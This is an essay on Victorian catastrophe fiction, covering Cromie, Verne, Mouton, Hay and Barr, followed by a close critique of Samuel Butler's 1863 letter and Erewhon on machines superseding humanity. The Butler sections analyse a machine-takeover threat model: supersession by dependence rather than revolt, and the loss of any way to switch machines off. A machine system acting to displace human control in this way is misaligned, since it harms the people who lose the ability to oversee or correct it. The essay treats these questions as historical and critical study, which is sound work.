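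Marcel stops Brande by sabotage. He finds the secret formula while Brande is drugged and asleep, and multiplies some of the figures by ten. He is no chemist, and expects this to work only because ordinary explosives need carefully balanced ingredients. The altered mixture destroys the island and raises an enormous wave, but the Earth survives. Marcel has already learned, however, that a second party under a man named Grey has gone to Labrador with orders to act if Brande has not done so by the end of 1900. Cromie writes in his preface that nobody has traced this expedition. The world remains at risk after Brande's death because he had shared what he knew.

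### Verne's weapon makers

SF Encyclopedia's *Verne, Jules* notes that villains are very rare in Verne's early books. *The Begum's Fortune* (1879), which he reworked from a manuscript by Paschal Grousset, has an outright villain in Professor Schultze, a German chemist. Schultze and a French doctor each inherit half of an Indian fortune and build cities in Oregon. The doctor's city is a model of public health. Schultze's is a steelworks that makes guns, and he wants to wipe out the French city to prove that his race is superior. He has one giant cannon and two kinds of shell. The first kind scatters fire, and the second contains liquid carbon dioxide, which turns to gas when the shell bursts and freezes and suffocates everyone nearby.

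Schultze fires once and misses, because his gun is too powerful. The shell leaves at ten kilometres a second and goes into orbit round the Earth. This is impossible, because an object thrown from the ground at that speed, with no further push, follows a path back to its starting point, so the shell would have come down somewhere. Schultze is ordering another attack when one of his carbon dioxide shells bursts in his office and freezes him at his desk.

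In *Facing the Flag* (1896), Thomas Roch, a French inventor, has designed a self-propelled explosive that can destroy any ship or fort within an area of about a hectare. Governments refuse to pay his price, and he goes insane. Pirates kidnap him from an American asylum and take him to their island, where he uses the weapon to sink a warship sent against them. When another ship raises the French flag, he cannot bring himself to fire on it and instead blows up the island, killing the pirates and himself.

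Neither weapon threatens the whole human race, but in both novels, as in Cromie's, disaster is only narrowly avoided. A miscalculation saves the French city, patriotism saves the French ship, and in Cromie's novel an amateur's tampering saves the world. No police force, army or treaty helps. Verne does suggest that the threats could have been stopped earlier. Roch was dangerous because he was bitter and badly guarded, and a government might have changed either. Schultze worked openly for years on a factory town that employed thousands of people, which an inspector could have found. A drop of water and a secret formula would be much harder to find, so prevention becomes harder as the weapon gets smaller and fewer people are needed to make it.

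### An Earth that overheats

Industrial damage ends life on Earth without any villain in "La Fin du monde" ("The End of the World"), published in 1872 by Eugène Mouton, a French magistrate who wrote comic stories. The story takes the form of a mock-scientific lecture. The speaker explains that the Earth will die of an illness brought on by excess. People multiply, clear the forests and burn the planet's stores of fuel faster and faster, until the heat they produce makes life impossible. The story ends with the dead Earth rolling frozen through space.

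Mouton was joking, but his material was not far-fetched to his readers. Ochlinski (2025), in *Manifestations littéraires de l'effondrement en 1872*, compares Mouton's story with a text from the same year by the novelist George Sand, and finds that people in France were already worried about deforestation, exhausted resources and a warming climate. Historians disagree about how typical such worries were of the century.

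Mouton's mechanism is waste heat, the warmth that every fire and engine gives off. In 1872 the world burned about 250 million tonnes of coal. Spread over the Earth's surface, that heat averaged about 0.0004 watts per square metre, or about two millionths of what the Earth absorbs from the sun. Mouton needs the heat to build up from year to year, but a warmer surface radiates more heat into space, so the temperature rises slightly and then settles.

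Mouton was right that burning fuel would warm the planet, but wrong about how. It does so mainly by adding carbon dioxide to the air, which slows the escape of heat. The carbon dioxide that people have added now traps around fifty times as much heat as all their energy use gives off. Mouton could have found the right explanation, because the Irish physicist John Tyndall had shown in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs radiant heat.

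Mouton's joke has a serious point, which is that waste heat would matter if growth never stopped. If coal burning had kept increasing tenfold every century after 1872, in less than six hundred years its heat would have equaled the heat the Earth absorbs from the sun. No single furnace in his story is faulty or unusually large, and a reader could not identify the one that made the total too great.

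### A fog that kills London

William Delisle Hay's *The Doom of the Great City* (1880) confines the damage to London. An old man in New Zealand, writing in 1942, tells his grandchildren how a fog killed the city's people in February 1882. He survived because he was visiting friends on higher ground outside the city. The next day he walked in to look for his mother and sister, through streets full of people who had choked where they stood, and found both women dead at home.

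In Hay's story, people are killed by ordinary London fog thickened with smoke from household fires and factories. Hay also spends many pages on the city's greed and vice, and his narrator regards the fog as a judgment on them. This makes the story similar to older religious tales of destruction, except that God does not have to send the disaster, because Londoners made the smoke themselves by heating their homes and earning a living.

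Fogs of this kind did kill people. In still winter weather, a layer of warm air can settle over cold air and trap smoke and sulphur dioxide from burning coal near the ground. A long fog early in 1880 caused many hundreds of extra deaths in London. The worst, in December 1952, lasted five days and killed at least 4,000 people, and perhaps 12,000, in a city of about eight million. That is at most one or two people in every thousand, chiefly the old, the very young and those with weak lungs or hearts. Hay's fog kills healthy people as well, all in one night, but coal smoke in the open air never becomes nearly concentrated enough to do that.

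Hay's sudden, total deaths make a better story, but they leave out why this sort of damage is so hard to prevent. If a fog had killed everybody in the first street it reached, coal fires would have ended quickly. Real fogs killed people who were often already ill, and their doctors could attribute the deaths to bronchitis. Londoners tolerated the smoke for another seventy years, until Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956.

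### Food made from the air

In 1892 the Scottish-Canadian journalist Robert Barr published "The Doom of London", in which a fog destroys the city. His "Within an Ace of the End of the World", which Glenn (2010), in *Radium-Age Eco-Catastrophes*, dates to April 1900, begins with a real speech from 1898. In it, the chemist Sir William Crookes warned that the world would soon run short of wheat, because crops need nitrogen and the natural deposits used as fertiliser were running out. He urged chemists to convert nitrogen from the air, which is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, into a form that plants can use.

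In Barr's story a young scientist named Herbert Bonsel does better by making food directly from the air with cheap electricity. Investors set up the Great Food Corporation, hunger disappears, and the factories multiply. John Rule, an Oxford scientist, warns that they are removing nitrogen and leaving the oxygen behind, but few people listen. As the proportion of oxygen rises, everyone becomes cheerful, then excited and reckless, and at last the world catches fire. The only survivors are Rule's small party in Oxford and a group of women at Vassar College in New York State, both of which had sealed themselves in.

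Chemists did learn to take nitrogen from the air, by a process that Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909, and much of the world now eats food grown with fertiliser made this way. Industry removes far too little nitrogen to cause Barr's disaster. Raising the share of oxygen from 21 to 30 per cent would mean removing nearly two-fifths of the nitrogen in the atmosphere, some 1.5 million billion tonnes. Fertiliser factories take about 150 million tonnes a year, so they would need ten million years. Bacteria in soil and water would meanwhile return most of the nitrogen to the air, since it does not stay for ever in food or in the people who eat it.

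The oxygen madness has a separate flaw. Removing nitrogen does not add oxygen, and breathing depends on the pressure of the oxygen itself, which would hardly change. But Barr is right about the fire. Nitrogen absorbs heat from a flame without helping it burn, so with less nitrogen in the air, fires would start more easily and spread faster.

Barr's story is the most instructive of the three about prevention because its harmful product is also the most useful. Bonsel's invention ends hunger, so anyone who wanted to shut down the factories would have to tell people to go without food. Checking the machinery wouldn't help, since every factory is in perfect order. Somebody would have to measure the air, add up the nitrogen all the factories were taking from it, and set a limit or find a way to put the nitrogen back. They would have to do this early, while the damage was still small and the warning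 was easiest to dismiss.

### When the company knows

Suppose that the directors of the Great Food Corporation read Rule's warning, believe it, and keep the factories running. The disaster is still not an accident, since nothing has failed. But the directors are not destroyers, even though they know that people will die. They want to sell food and gain nothing from the fire, so if an engineer offered them a free device that returned the nitrogen to the air, they would install it at once. Brande would throw such a device into the sea, because the end of the world is the purpose of his work.

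By this test the directors are reckless, like the Gun Club, rather than destroyers. Their knowledge makes them far more blameworthy than Mouton's stokers, who don't know what they are doing, and if they are certain of the result they may be nearly as guilty as Brande. But the classification concerns what they are trying to do, and therefore what would stop them. A company could become a destroyer if it profited from the harm itself. For example, if it sold bottled air to people choking on its fumes, it would have a reason to refuse a free filter.

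One weakness of the test is that filters are seldom free. A company that would accept a free remedy may fight an expensive one, hide its measurements and pay experts to contradict Rule. Its victims then face an opponent as stubborn as a deliberate enemy. Information alone achieves nothing with such a company, although it might be enough for one that did not know about the damage.

British alkali makers were in a similar position. They produced soda for soap and glass by a process that released clouds of hydrochloric acid gas, which killed trees and crops for miles around. They almost certainly noticed the damage, and from 1836 they could have used William Gossage's tower, which absorbed the gas in trickling water. Many used it badly or not at all, and some built taller chimneys, which spread the acid further. In 1863, the year of Kennedy's boiler, Parliament required them to condense at least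 95 per cent of the gas and appointed an inspector to check. Most of the works complied within about a year, and manufacturers later made money by turning the captured acid into bleach.

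## Machines as humanity's successors: Butler's letter of 1863

In "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving so quickly that they would one day replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. The catastrophe he described involves no deaths, breakdowns or poisoned air. Butler thought people might live quite comfortably under the machines, but he still wanted every machine destroyed.

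### A sheep farmer who read Darwin

Butler was 27 when the letter appeared. The son of a clergyman, he had gone to Shrewsbury School and then to Cambridge, where he took a first-class degree in classics in 1858. Robinson (1990), in *Butler, Samuel*, explains that he wanted to escape the church, the law and his family, so he refused to become a priest and persuaded his father to pay for him to emigrate. Butler later told Darwin that he "could not conscientiously take orders" and had hoped to study art, but went to New Zealand instead because his father disapproved so strongly.

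Butler landed in January 1860 and explored parts of the Canterbury province. He then set up a sheep run called Mesopotamia, west of the upper Rangitata River, where he lived in simple huts (Calder, in *Samuel Butler's New Zealand home*). The run was about 90 miles from Christchurch, and Butler told Darwin that he worked on it "like a common servant". He had doubled his capital by the time he went home in 1864, according to Nineteenth Century New Zealand Artists' *Butler, Samuel 1835–1902*. He left suddenly, and Swarbrick, in *Samuel Butler's sheep station*, reports a belief that he did so because of an unhappy love affair. Butler himself said he left because he expected prices to fall, which they did.

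The *Origin* reached Butler soon after he arrived in New Zealand. He admitted that he knew nothing of natural history, but the book fascinated him. In December 1862 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his unsigned dialogue between an admirer of Darwin and a friend who dislikes the book. The dialogue, which opens his posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), uses local examples. The settlers' cats eat the quail and multiply, until famine leaves only the strongest and most cunning cats alive, much as a farmer improves a flock by culling it. A copy reached Darwin, who thought the dialogue so clear and accurate that he tried to get an English magazine to reprint it.

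A hostile article followed in the *Press*, and Butler believed the Bishop of Wellington had written it. He replied under the initials A. M., and in that character called the dialogue's author rash and "evidently well satisfied with himself". In another letter, A. M. distinguishes a theory from a speculation. A theorist has looked at a thing until he sees it clearly, whereas a speculator has climbed to a height and glimpsed a distant object he cannot quite make out. By this standard, "Darwin Among the Machines" is a speculation.

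The *Press* published Butler's letter on 13 June 1863 with the signature "Cellarius", Latin for the keeper of a cellar and so probably a pun on "butler". *Butler and Mesopotamia* (Primrose, 1960) quotes a later preface in which Butler says he wrote the letter in the upper Rangitata district. Nine days after it appeared, the paper published another letter from A. M., this time about hybrid ducks.

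### From the lever to the inferior race

Butler starts with the simplest machines, such as the lever and the wedge, and compares them with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. He calls machines "mechanical life", a new kingdom that has followed the animals as the animals followed the plants. He then asks what sort of creature will succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth", and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

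1. Machines improve far faster than plants and animals do.
2. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living species.
3. People keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate and run themselves, which "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race".
4. Machines will therefore overtake people, who in the course of ages will find themselves "the inferior race".

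Butler expects the machines to be better than people as well as stronger. They will feel no jealousy, avarice or guilt, and will escape "the insolence of office" and other miseries that he borrows from Hamlet's speech about suicide. When the *Press* reprinted the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in 1935, it kept Butler's question about man's successor but left out this whole passage, which contains his answer.

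The first premise was true of the machines Butler knew. The earliest practical steam engines, built from 1712, turned about half of one per cent of the heat in their coal into work. By the 1840s the best pumping engines in Cornwall managed more than ten per cent, a twentyfold improvement in about 130 years. Horses hardly changed in that time. In his dialogue Butler had allowed hundreds of millions of years for a camel and a pig to develop their differences.

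Rapid improvement need not continue, however. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that the temperatures between which a heat engine works limit its efficiency. With steam at 200°C and a condenser at 40°C, no engine can turn more than about a third of the heat into work. In Butler's dialogue, the reply to this kind of objection is that nobody may reject Darwin's conclusions without showing that variation has a limit. That is a fair demand of a critic, but a forecaster also needs some reason to think the limit is far away. Butler's best reason would have been that inventors can abandon a type of machine that has reached its limit and start on another.

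### The watch and the clock

Butler uses the watch as an example of mechanical evolution. He writes that machines have often shrunk as they improved, just as some of the lowest vertebrates were once far larger than their living descendants. He describes the watch as a descendant of "the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century". One day everyone may use watches, he adds, and clocks will then become extinct like the ancient reptiles.

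The history of the watch supports Butler's first two premises. Early clocks ran on falling weights, so they had to stay in one place. In the fifteenth century makers began to use a coiled spring instead, which allowed them to make clocks small enough to carry. Early watches could gain or lose hours in a day. In 1675 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens published a design with a fine spiral spring that steadied the swing of the balance wheel, and the error fell to around ten minutes a day. Over centuries rather than millions of years, makers varied their designs, apprentices copied them, and customers decided which ones lasted.

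Butler's forecast about clocks was wrong. Clocks spread along with watches, because a whole town can read a clock on a tower and a family can read one on the kitchen wall. A better machine replaces an older one only if both do the same job.

People and machines compete for some jobs. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, and most were gone by 1860 because power looms wove cloth more cheaply. But mill owners still decided what to weave, whom to employ and when to replace the looms. To succeed humanity in Butler's sense, machines would have to take over those decisions too.

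### Whom does selection benefit?

Butler's own sheep were evidence that people benefit when they do the selecting. Wild cats evolve to catch more food for themselves, while farmed sheep evolve to grow more wool for the farmer, and many modern breeds suffer if nobody shears them. Nobody would buy a watch that ran only some of the time, and if usefulness to people decides which machines survive, machines should evolve as sheep do, into more and more convenient servants.

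Although the second premise therefore seems to lead away from Butler's conclusion, it can still support it, at least in part, because buyers choose one machine at a time, for their own advantage, and can together bring about a result that none of them wanted. In the 1820s Manchester mill owners, tired of strikes by their skilled spinners, asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning machine that would run itself, and he produced the self-acting mule. Once some mills had it, their rivals had a strong reason to buy it too. Together, such purchases made the industry more reliant on machinery and favoured machines that needed less human attention.

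Butler made this point himself nine years later in *Erewhon*. He writes that machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so they have got people "to do their struggling for them", and that anyone who stops improving machines "is left behind in the race of competition".

But a species can multiply under human selection without ruling anyone. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today, far more than any wild bird species, because people want to eat them and their eggs. Machines could become just as numerous and necessary while remaining just as powerless. The second premise explains why there will be more machines and why people will find them harder to give up, but not how machines would come to rule people.

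### The objection of 1910

In 1910 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald published an article called "Machines and Living Creatures" in the *Scientific American Supplement*. He argued that both transform energy and evolve towards greater efficiency by losing parts they can spare and developing special organs for particular tasks. *Babbage Meets Darwin* traces only one later reference to the article, an editorial in *Century Path* the same year. Followers of theosophy, a movement seeking a hidden wisdom common to all religions, published this weekly magazine at Point Loma in San Diego, according to the Center for Research Libraries' catalogue. The editorial objected that biological evolution is a poor model for technology, because machines evolve only when people consciously select them.

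The editorial was aimed at Ostwald, but the objection applies equally to Butler, who had already accepted the fact behind it. In a footnote to his letter, he contrasts "human selection" with natural selection, using his tobacco pipe as an example. Early pipes had a broad, flat projection under the bowl that let smokers rest them on a table without burning it. By 1863 this had shrunk to a useless knob, like the remains of a lost limb. Butler suggests that such leftovers are rarer in machines than in animals because people discard useless parts faster than natural selection does. Conscious selection therefore helps explain why machines improve so fast.

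A critic would have to show that the selector's consciousness changes the result. Darwin began the *Origin* with domestic animals, and described how breeders who merely keep their best animals can transform a breed over generations without meaning to, which he called unconscious selection. Similarly, a man who buys a watch chooses it consciously but doesn't intend to decide the future of timekeeping. Taylor and Dorin describe a 1933 story by Laurence Manning, *The Call of the Mech-Men*, in which robots from another world laugh at the belief that humans are masters of their machines. The robots think machines on Earth are evolving "with humans doing all work".

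Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, went further in "Ye Machine", a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He imagined a machine that could make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The copies best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep working longest, so natural selection would operate without anyone choosing. This is the best reply to *Century Path*, although nobody there could have read it, since the paper was not published until 1994. People have selected the machines built so far, but machines that copied themselves could evolve without human selection, though Marshall did not show that anyone could build them.

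The objection still matters somewhat in practice. Unlike natural selection, people can foresee where their choices are leading and agree on different ones. The engineers and mill owners who set up boiler inspections in 1854 changed which boilers stayed in use. As long as machines depend on human selection, people who fear the outcome can try to change the selection, without having to choose between letting it run and destroying every machine.

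### Power, self-control and intellect

The third premise compares self-regulation to intellect, and the best-known self-regulating device of Butler's day was the steam engine's governor. Two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens again. The governor keeps the engine close to the speed the engineer has chosen, without anyone adjusting the valve.

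A governor holds a quantity near a target that somebody else has set. People can do that too, but they can also compare targets, make plans and decide a target is not worth having. Butler blurs this difference when he says that machines will surpass us in "that moral quality of self-control". Moral self-control means resisting temptation, and a governor has no temptations, so its steadiness is self-control only in a mechanical sense.

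Power does not give a machine control over itself, either. The *Great Eastern* had more powerful engines than any earlier ship, but on her first trip to sea, in September 1859, a water heater around one of the funnels burst because somebody had left a valve shut. The explosion killed several stokers. Even control over itself would not give a machine control over people. Victorian mill workers lost wages if they were late by the factory clock, but they were obeying the owner who had set the hours, and some owners were known to put the clock back.

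Butler's step from a governor to a ruler requires a machine that can learn and form its own plans. His letter describes no such machine, but Marshall's paper does. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes Marshall's design for a mechanical brain full of wheels. When two wheels turn together, the machine joins them with a loose band, which it tightens each time they do so again. Eventually, turning one wheel turns the other, so the machine has learned to associate two things. Marshall added a second set of wheels to work out the results of possible actions before taking them. He meant the design as a thought experiment, but he thought a very powerful machine of this sort might discover laws that people had missed and "dig for its own coal".

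### "The machines" and "us"

Butler writes that "the machines are gaining ground upon us", which treats machines as one side in a conflict with humans. But a pump and a watch have no common purpose, and two rival mills may use identical looms to ruin each other. Butler raised this difficulty himself in 1865, when he told the *Press* that it was a mistake "to consider the machines as identities".

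This difficulty weakens Butler's main argument less than it might seem. Machines could become dominant without a common plan, provided that many separate changes all moved power toward them. Humans came to dominate horses without deciding collectively to do so, as thousands of separate groups tamed, traded and bred them, often while fighting one another.

Butler also promises that the machines will treat humans well. His phrase "the beneficent rule of the machines" suggests a government with a policy, but if there are only separate machines, each with its own function, nobody can promise what they will do.

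The word "us" is just as misleading. Butler says that more men every day are "bound down as slaves" to tend machines. A ship's stoker might well have agreed, but he shovelled coal because the shipowner paid him to, and the owner did not tend machines himself. The growing number of stokers and machine-minders shows that some people had used machines to gain power over others, but it is poor evidence that machines had gained power over workers and owners alike.

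### The argument from horses and dogs

Butler next considers how the machines will treat us. Man will be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off as a domestic animal than in "his present wild state". Butler argues that we treat our animals kindly because we need them, and that the machines will need us too. People will have to feed them, mend them, help them reproduce, and bury their dead or turn the corpses into new machines.

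Butler illustrates how much humans and machines need each other by imagining that every animal in Great Britain except man dies and all foreign trade stops. The loss of human life would be terrible. Likewise, if people disappeared, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse".

Butler's account of farming is hard to believe, especially from a man who farmed sheep. He says owners give animals whatever "experience teaches us to be best for them", and that meat-eating has added more to the animals' happiness than it has taken away. Yet in 1822 Parliament had made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep, a law that would have been unnecessary if owners' need for their animals had been enough to protect them. Butler also says that man under the machines will "even improve", but in his dialogue a flock improves because the farmer culls the weaker sheep.

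Farming since Butler's time has made the comparison bleaker. People rely on hens for more than a trillion eggs a year. Many hens live in cages that give each bird less floor space than a sheet of office paper, and hatcheries kill the male chicks of laying breeds soon after they hatch because they will never lay. Farmers need enough hens alive and laying, but that gives them no reason to care whether a hen enjoys her life or to keep one that has stopped laying.

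Butler might answer that machines "cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep", since they would want our labour rather than our flesh. But that would not stop them from overworking people, or help those who were too old or ill to tend a machine. Butler himself later sounded less confident. In 1863 it was "reasonable to suppose" that machines would treat us kindly, but in *Erewhon* (1872) there is only "reason to hope" so, and they will rule us "with a rod of iron".

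The argument also conflicts with Butler's description of the machines' character. Machines that look after people because they need them must want to go on running, but he has just given them "a spirit that knows no wants". Creatures that wanted nothing would have no reason to harm, feed or protect us.

### When the machines no longer need us

Even if the argument were sound, it would hold only until machines develop reproductive organs. Until then, Butler writes, they are "entirely dependent upon man" for the survival of their kind. He cannot decide whether they ever will develop them. He says that the birth of young machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he admits that the organs may develop, because people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He notes that machines already help to make machines, though he adds that their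 days of courtship and marriage seem very remote.

Machines that could build other machines would still need people to mine and carry coal and repair breakdowns, unless they could do those jobs too. This need is the only reason Butler gives for expecting machines to treat people kindly. Each job they took over would weaken it, and he never says what would happen once they had taken over every job.

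The history of horses gives some idea of how people might fare under such machines. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. This happened without any hostility towards horses, and many farmers were fond of theirs. Farmers sold some for slaughter, bred fewer, and used the land that had grown oats for other crops. Dogs did much better, because people like their company whether or not the dogs work. Butler's machines have no passions, so they would presumably not keep people as pets out of affection.

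Butler's machines supersede humanity without ever hating or deceiving anyone, and he thinks they will be morally better than we are. People carry out every step by inventing, buying and improving machines they find useful. In a revolt, by contrast, the machines would be enemies, as Victor Frankenstein expected his creature's descendants to be.

Revolt and supersession call for different precautions. Someone who fears a revolt will watch for disobedience and feel safer with obedient machines. But obedience does not protect against supersession, because people go on buying obedient, reliable machines until they cannot do without them. Someone who fears supersession has to watch which decisions people are handing over to machines, and whether they could take those decisions back.

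### War to the death

Despite these assurances, Butler calls for "war to the death" against the machines. He wants "every machine of every sort" destroyed and humanity returned to its "primeval condition". Since he counts the lever as the ancestor of all machinery, this would presumably include simple tools such as spades, ploughs and scissors.

Butler does not explain why people should fight a future in which they will be "probably better off". One possible reason is that the comfort might end once machines could reproduce, though he never connects the two points. Another is that people value governing themselves, even badly, more than being well looked after. His appeal to "the well-wisher of his species" suggests something like this.

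Butler then expects some readers to object that destroying every machine is impossible. He replies that this only "proves that the mischief is already done", because it would mean that people are already slaves to something they created and can no longer destroy. If they can still destroy the machines, he argues, they should do it at once.

The trap depends on two meanings of "impossible". People in 1863 could smash machines, and some had done so. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops and wrecked the frames that threatened their wages. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made frame-breaking a hanging offence. The Luddites lost to other people who wanted to keep the frames.

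Destroying every machine was impossible only in the sense that much of Britain would have starved without ploughs, mills and ships. But Butler has already said that Britain would also suffer terribly if it lost its animals, and he does not conclude that farmers are slaves to their cows. By his own comparison, people can control something they desperately need, so being unable to give up machines does not prove that we serve them.

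Dependence is still dangerous because it removes a way out. A farmer who relies on his cattle can sell a vicious bull because he can manage without that one animal. A country that relied on machines for all its food could not switch them off if they began to do harm, even if they had no will of their own and had never sought power. The competition Butler described in *Erewhon* makes this worse, since any mill or nation that gave up its machines alone would fall behind. A country would therefore need to secure a way out before everyone needs the machines, when the danger looks most remote and giving them up would be easiest.

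## Reproduction, consciousness and the ban on machines in Erewhon

In July 1865 Butler, who was by then in London studying to be a painter, published two contradictory articles about machines. "The Mechanical Creation", in a London paper called the *Reasoner*, expanded his 1863 letter about machines replacing humanity. Four weeks later the Christchurch *Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), in which he treated the letter as another correspondent's and dismissed it as mistaken. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he wrote the dismissal first. He was therefore developing two rival accounts at once, rather than simply changing his mind. In 1872 he gave both to characters in his novel *Erewhon*, in which a country bans most of its machines and fights a civil war over the ban.

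### Machines as extra limbs

Butler opens "Lucubratio Ebria" by saying he has drunk a glass of hot whisky and water, and leaves readers to decide how much it influenced the article. He argues that a tool is a limb its owner can put down. He suggests that an ape that carried a stick for long enough grew used to standing upright, then found that it could use the stick to beat its younger brothers and as a lever. After that, people improved themselves by adding to their bodies. An Englishman has an umbrella for wet weather, keeps his memory in a pocket-book, and shares a train, which Butler describes as a giant foot, with five hundred other passengers. Butler calls this creature a "machinate mammal". Bees have an advanced society but nothing like a hand, so they never took up tools, and their way of life hardly changes from one century to the next.

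Fossils give little support to the idea that using sticks led human ancestors to walk upright. Those ancestors walked upright more than three and a half million years ago, before the oldest stone tools yet found. Chimpanzees also use sticks but have not become upright walkers.

The article is more useful on money, where it argues that if machines are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor. Butler proposes to measure people by the horse-power they can afford to set in motion, and calls the Rothschild banking family the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He now treats a man who can pay for a passage to England as a different kind of animal from one who can't, whereas in 1863 he had written of machines gaining ground on "us", as if shipowners and stokers were in the same position.

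### The professor's book

The narrator of *Erewhon* (an anagram of "nowhere") is a young sheep farmer who crosses an unexplored mountain range and finds a healthy, handsome people who put the sick on trial and treat embezzlers as patients. The main road to their capital was once a railway, and the ruins of a station stand near his host's garden, but he travels by carriage, covering about thirty-five miles a day at best. He learns that about five hundred years earlier the country had better machines than Victorian England. Then a professor of hypothetics, the study of imaginary cases, wrote a book to prove that machines would supplant the human race. Butler gives three chapters to the narrator's translation of it, "The Book of the Machines".

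The professor begins with the Earth when it was a hot ball of rock. An observer who knew no science would have been sure, wrongly, that nothing conscious could ever come out of it. In the same way, the professor argues, the fact that machines have little consciousness now is "no security" against their having more later. He adds that a mollusc also has little consciousness, that machines have advanced greatly in a thousand years, and that the world may last another twenty million.

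This shows that conscious machines are possible, but not that they are likely, since most of the rock that was once hot never became conscious. The professor expects more of machines because they improve quickly, but the improvements he can point to are in strength, accuracy and self-regulation, which are not evidence that an engine has begun to feel anything.

He also tries to blur the line between living things and mechanisms. A certain plant closes its petals on a fly but ignores a raindrop. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. "What is consciousness if this is not consciousness?" he asks. His better argument doesn't depend on whether plants are conscious. If such actions are partly conscious, an engine's may be too. If they are not, and evolution is true, people descend from things with no consciousness at all, so conscious machines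 could also descend from unconscious ones.

The professor's critics object that an engine has no will, because it must run when the steam is up, whereas the driver can stop it whenever he pleases. The professor replies that the driver stops it only when something makes him, such as a station, an obstruction or an order from the employers who provide his food and warmth. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that predictable behaviour rules out a mind, but it doesn't show that the engine and the driver have much in common beyond the fact that causes determine what they both do.

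The professor admits that a machine "shows badly in a dilemma" and can cope with fewer emergencies than a man. He replies that an oyster also copes with few, and that engineers keep the designs that cope with more. But he doubts that it will ever be safe to trust "the moral sense of any machine", although Butler had predicted in 1863 that machines would be morally better than people.

### How machines breed

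In the 1863 letter, Butler was unsure whether machines would ever develop reproductive organs. The professor thinks the beginnings of these organs already exist, spread over many different machines. His opponents point out that no two steam engines have ever produced offspring, and he answers in four steps.

1. A machine that systematically produces another machine has a reproductive system, because that is all the term means.
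2. Outside help does not disqualify it. Red clover cannot set seed unless a bumblebee visits the flower, yet nobody denies that clover reproduces. People may stand to machines as the bee does to clover.
3. Offspring need not look like the parent. A machine that makes thimbles is not a thimble, but then a butterfly lays an egg, not a butterfly.
4. Not every member has to breed. Most ants and bees never do, and certain machines may breed for all the rest.

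He concludes that a complicated machine is really "a city or society". One machine makes one part of a steam engine, another makes a different part, and another department puts the parts together.

The most original idea in Erewhon is that machines can reproduce as a group, even if none of them can copy itself. The group reproduces if its members can together make and assemble every kind of machine in it. A lathe can cut the screws for a new lathe, and a planing machine can flatten the new lathe's bed, but neither can build a lathe alone. Victorian workshops came fairly close to this for metal parts, but still needed people for everything else.

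Settlers in New Zealand sowed red clover but had to keep importing seed, because the country had no bumblebees until a society in Canterbury, Butler's old province, released some in 1885. The professor is right that the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system. But if machines need people in order to reproduce, people could also stop them, since people, unlike bees, can understand what they are helping to produce and refuse.

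The analogy also leaves out inheritance. A species evolves only if offspring inherit the differences that made their parents successful. When a Victorian engineer improved the valve of one locomotive, the next locomotive had the new valve only if somebody altered the drawing. Machines were helping to make machines in 1872, but the drawings served as their heredity, and people controlled the drawings.

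### Why people go on breeding them

The professor says that people help the machines out of greed. He writes that the machines have exploited a "grovelling preference" for material gain over the life of the spirit, and that they "serve that they may rule". Machines have no such intentions, but the argument holds without them, since each buyer gains at once and the loss of independence comes later.

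Manufacturers can make money by improving how machines breed as well as by improving the machines themselves. The professor writes that they spend "an incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on breeding because they believe it is in their interest. These improvements build on one another. An accurate lathe cuts an accurate screw, which goes into a still more accurate lathe. The London engineer Henry Maudslay had made his name with such work from about 1800.

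The professor is most alarmed that machines have begun to eat. A spade or plough is powered by the food of the person or horse that moves it, but a steam engine burns its own fuel. He makes too much of this difference, since the engine still needs a stoker, whom he himself calls its cook. He is more persuasive about people's dependence on steam. Steam has allowed the population to grow, so taking it away suddenly would be like doubling the population without any more food. England and Wales had about nine million people in 1801 and nearly twenty-three million in 1871. He thinks people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their tools, including knives and clothing, and the knowledge of how to make more. Unlike Butler in 1863, he therefore does not call for every machine to be destroyed.

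Some of the professor's countrymen reply that life under the machines would be comfortable and that the change is at least ten thousand years away. He does not dispute that it would be comfortable, but he calls such a future dishonourable and says he would be as horrified to have successors greater than humans as to learn that his remotest ancestors had not been human. Yet part of his own argument is that humans descended from things without minds. If people can accept that descent and keep their self-respect, he has given them no reason to lose it over their descendants.

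### The reply

Only one Erewhonian writer seriously tries to answer him, using the argument of "Lucubratio Ebria". The writer describes a spade as an extension of the digger's forearm, with the handle as a joint and the blade as a new kind of hand. He argues that machines can no more replace people than legs can. His one serious fear is that with so many artificial limbs, the weak will survive as easily as the strong, and the human body will eventually waste away.

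The reply that machines are human limbs suits a spade very well, because the spade stops when the digger does, but it suits self-acting machines less and less as they improve. A self-acting spinning mule goes on working while its owner is asleep in another town, and it is part of him only in the sense that he owns it. It is not a limb of the worker who minds it either, since the owner can dismiss the worker and keep the mule.

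Treating machines as limbs does not remove the danger that people will be unable to give them up, because people can depend on a limb as they do on an organ. The strength of the reply is that it draws attention to who owns the machines. The professor writes as if machines were gaining power over people in general, while his critic observes that bankers and merchants can send a message across the country in a second and the poor must wait days or weeks. The critic, however, finds this inequality admirable and thinks the poor respect the rich as a dog respects a man.

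### Two hundred and seventy-one years

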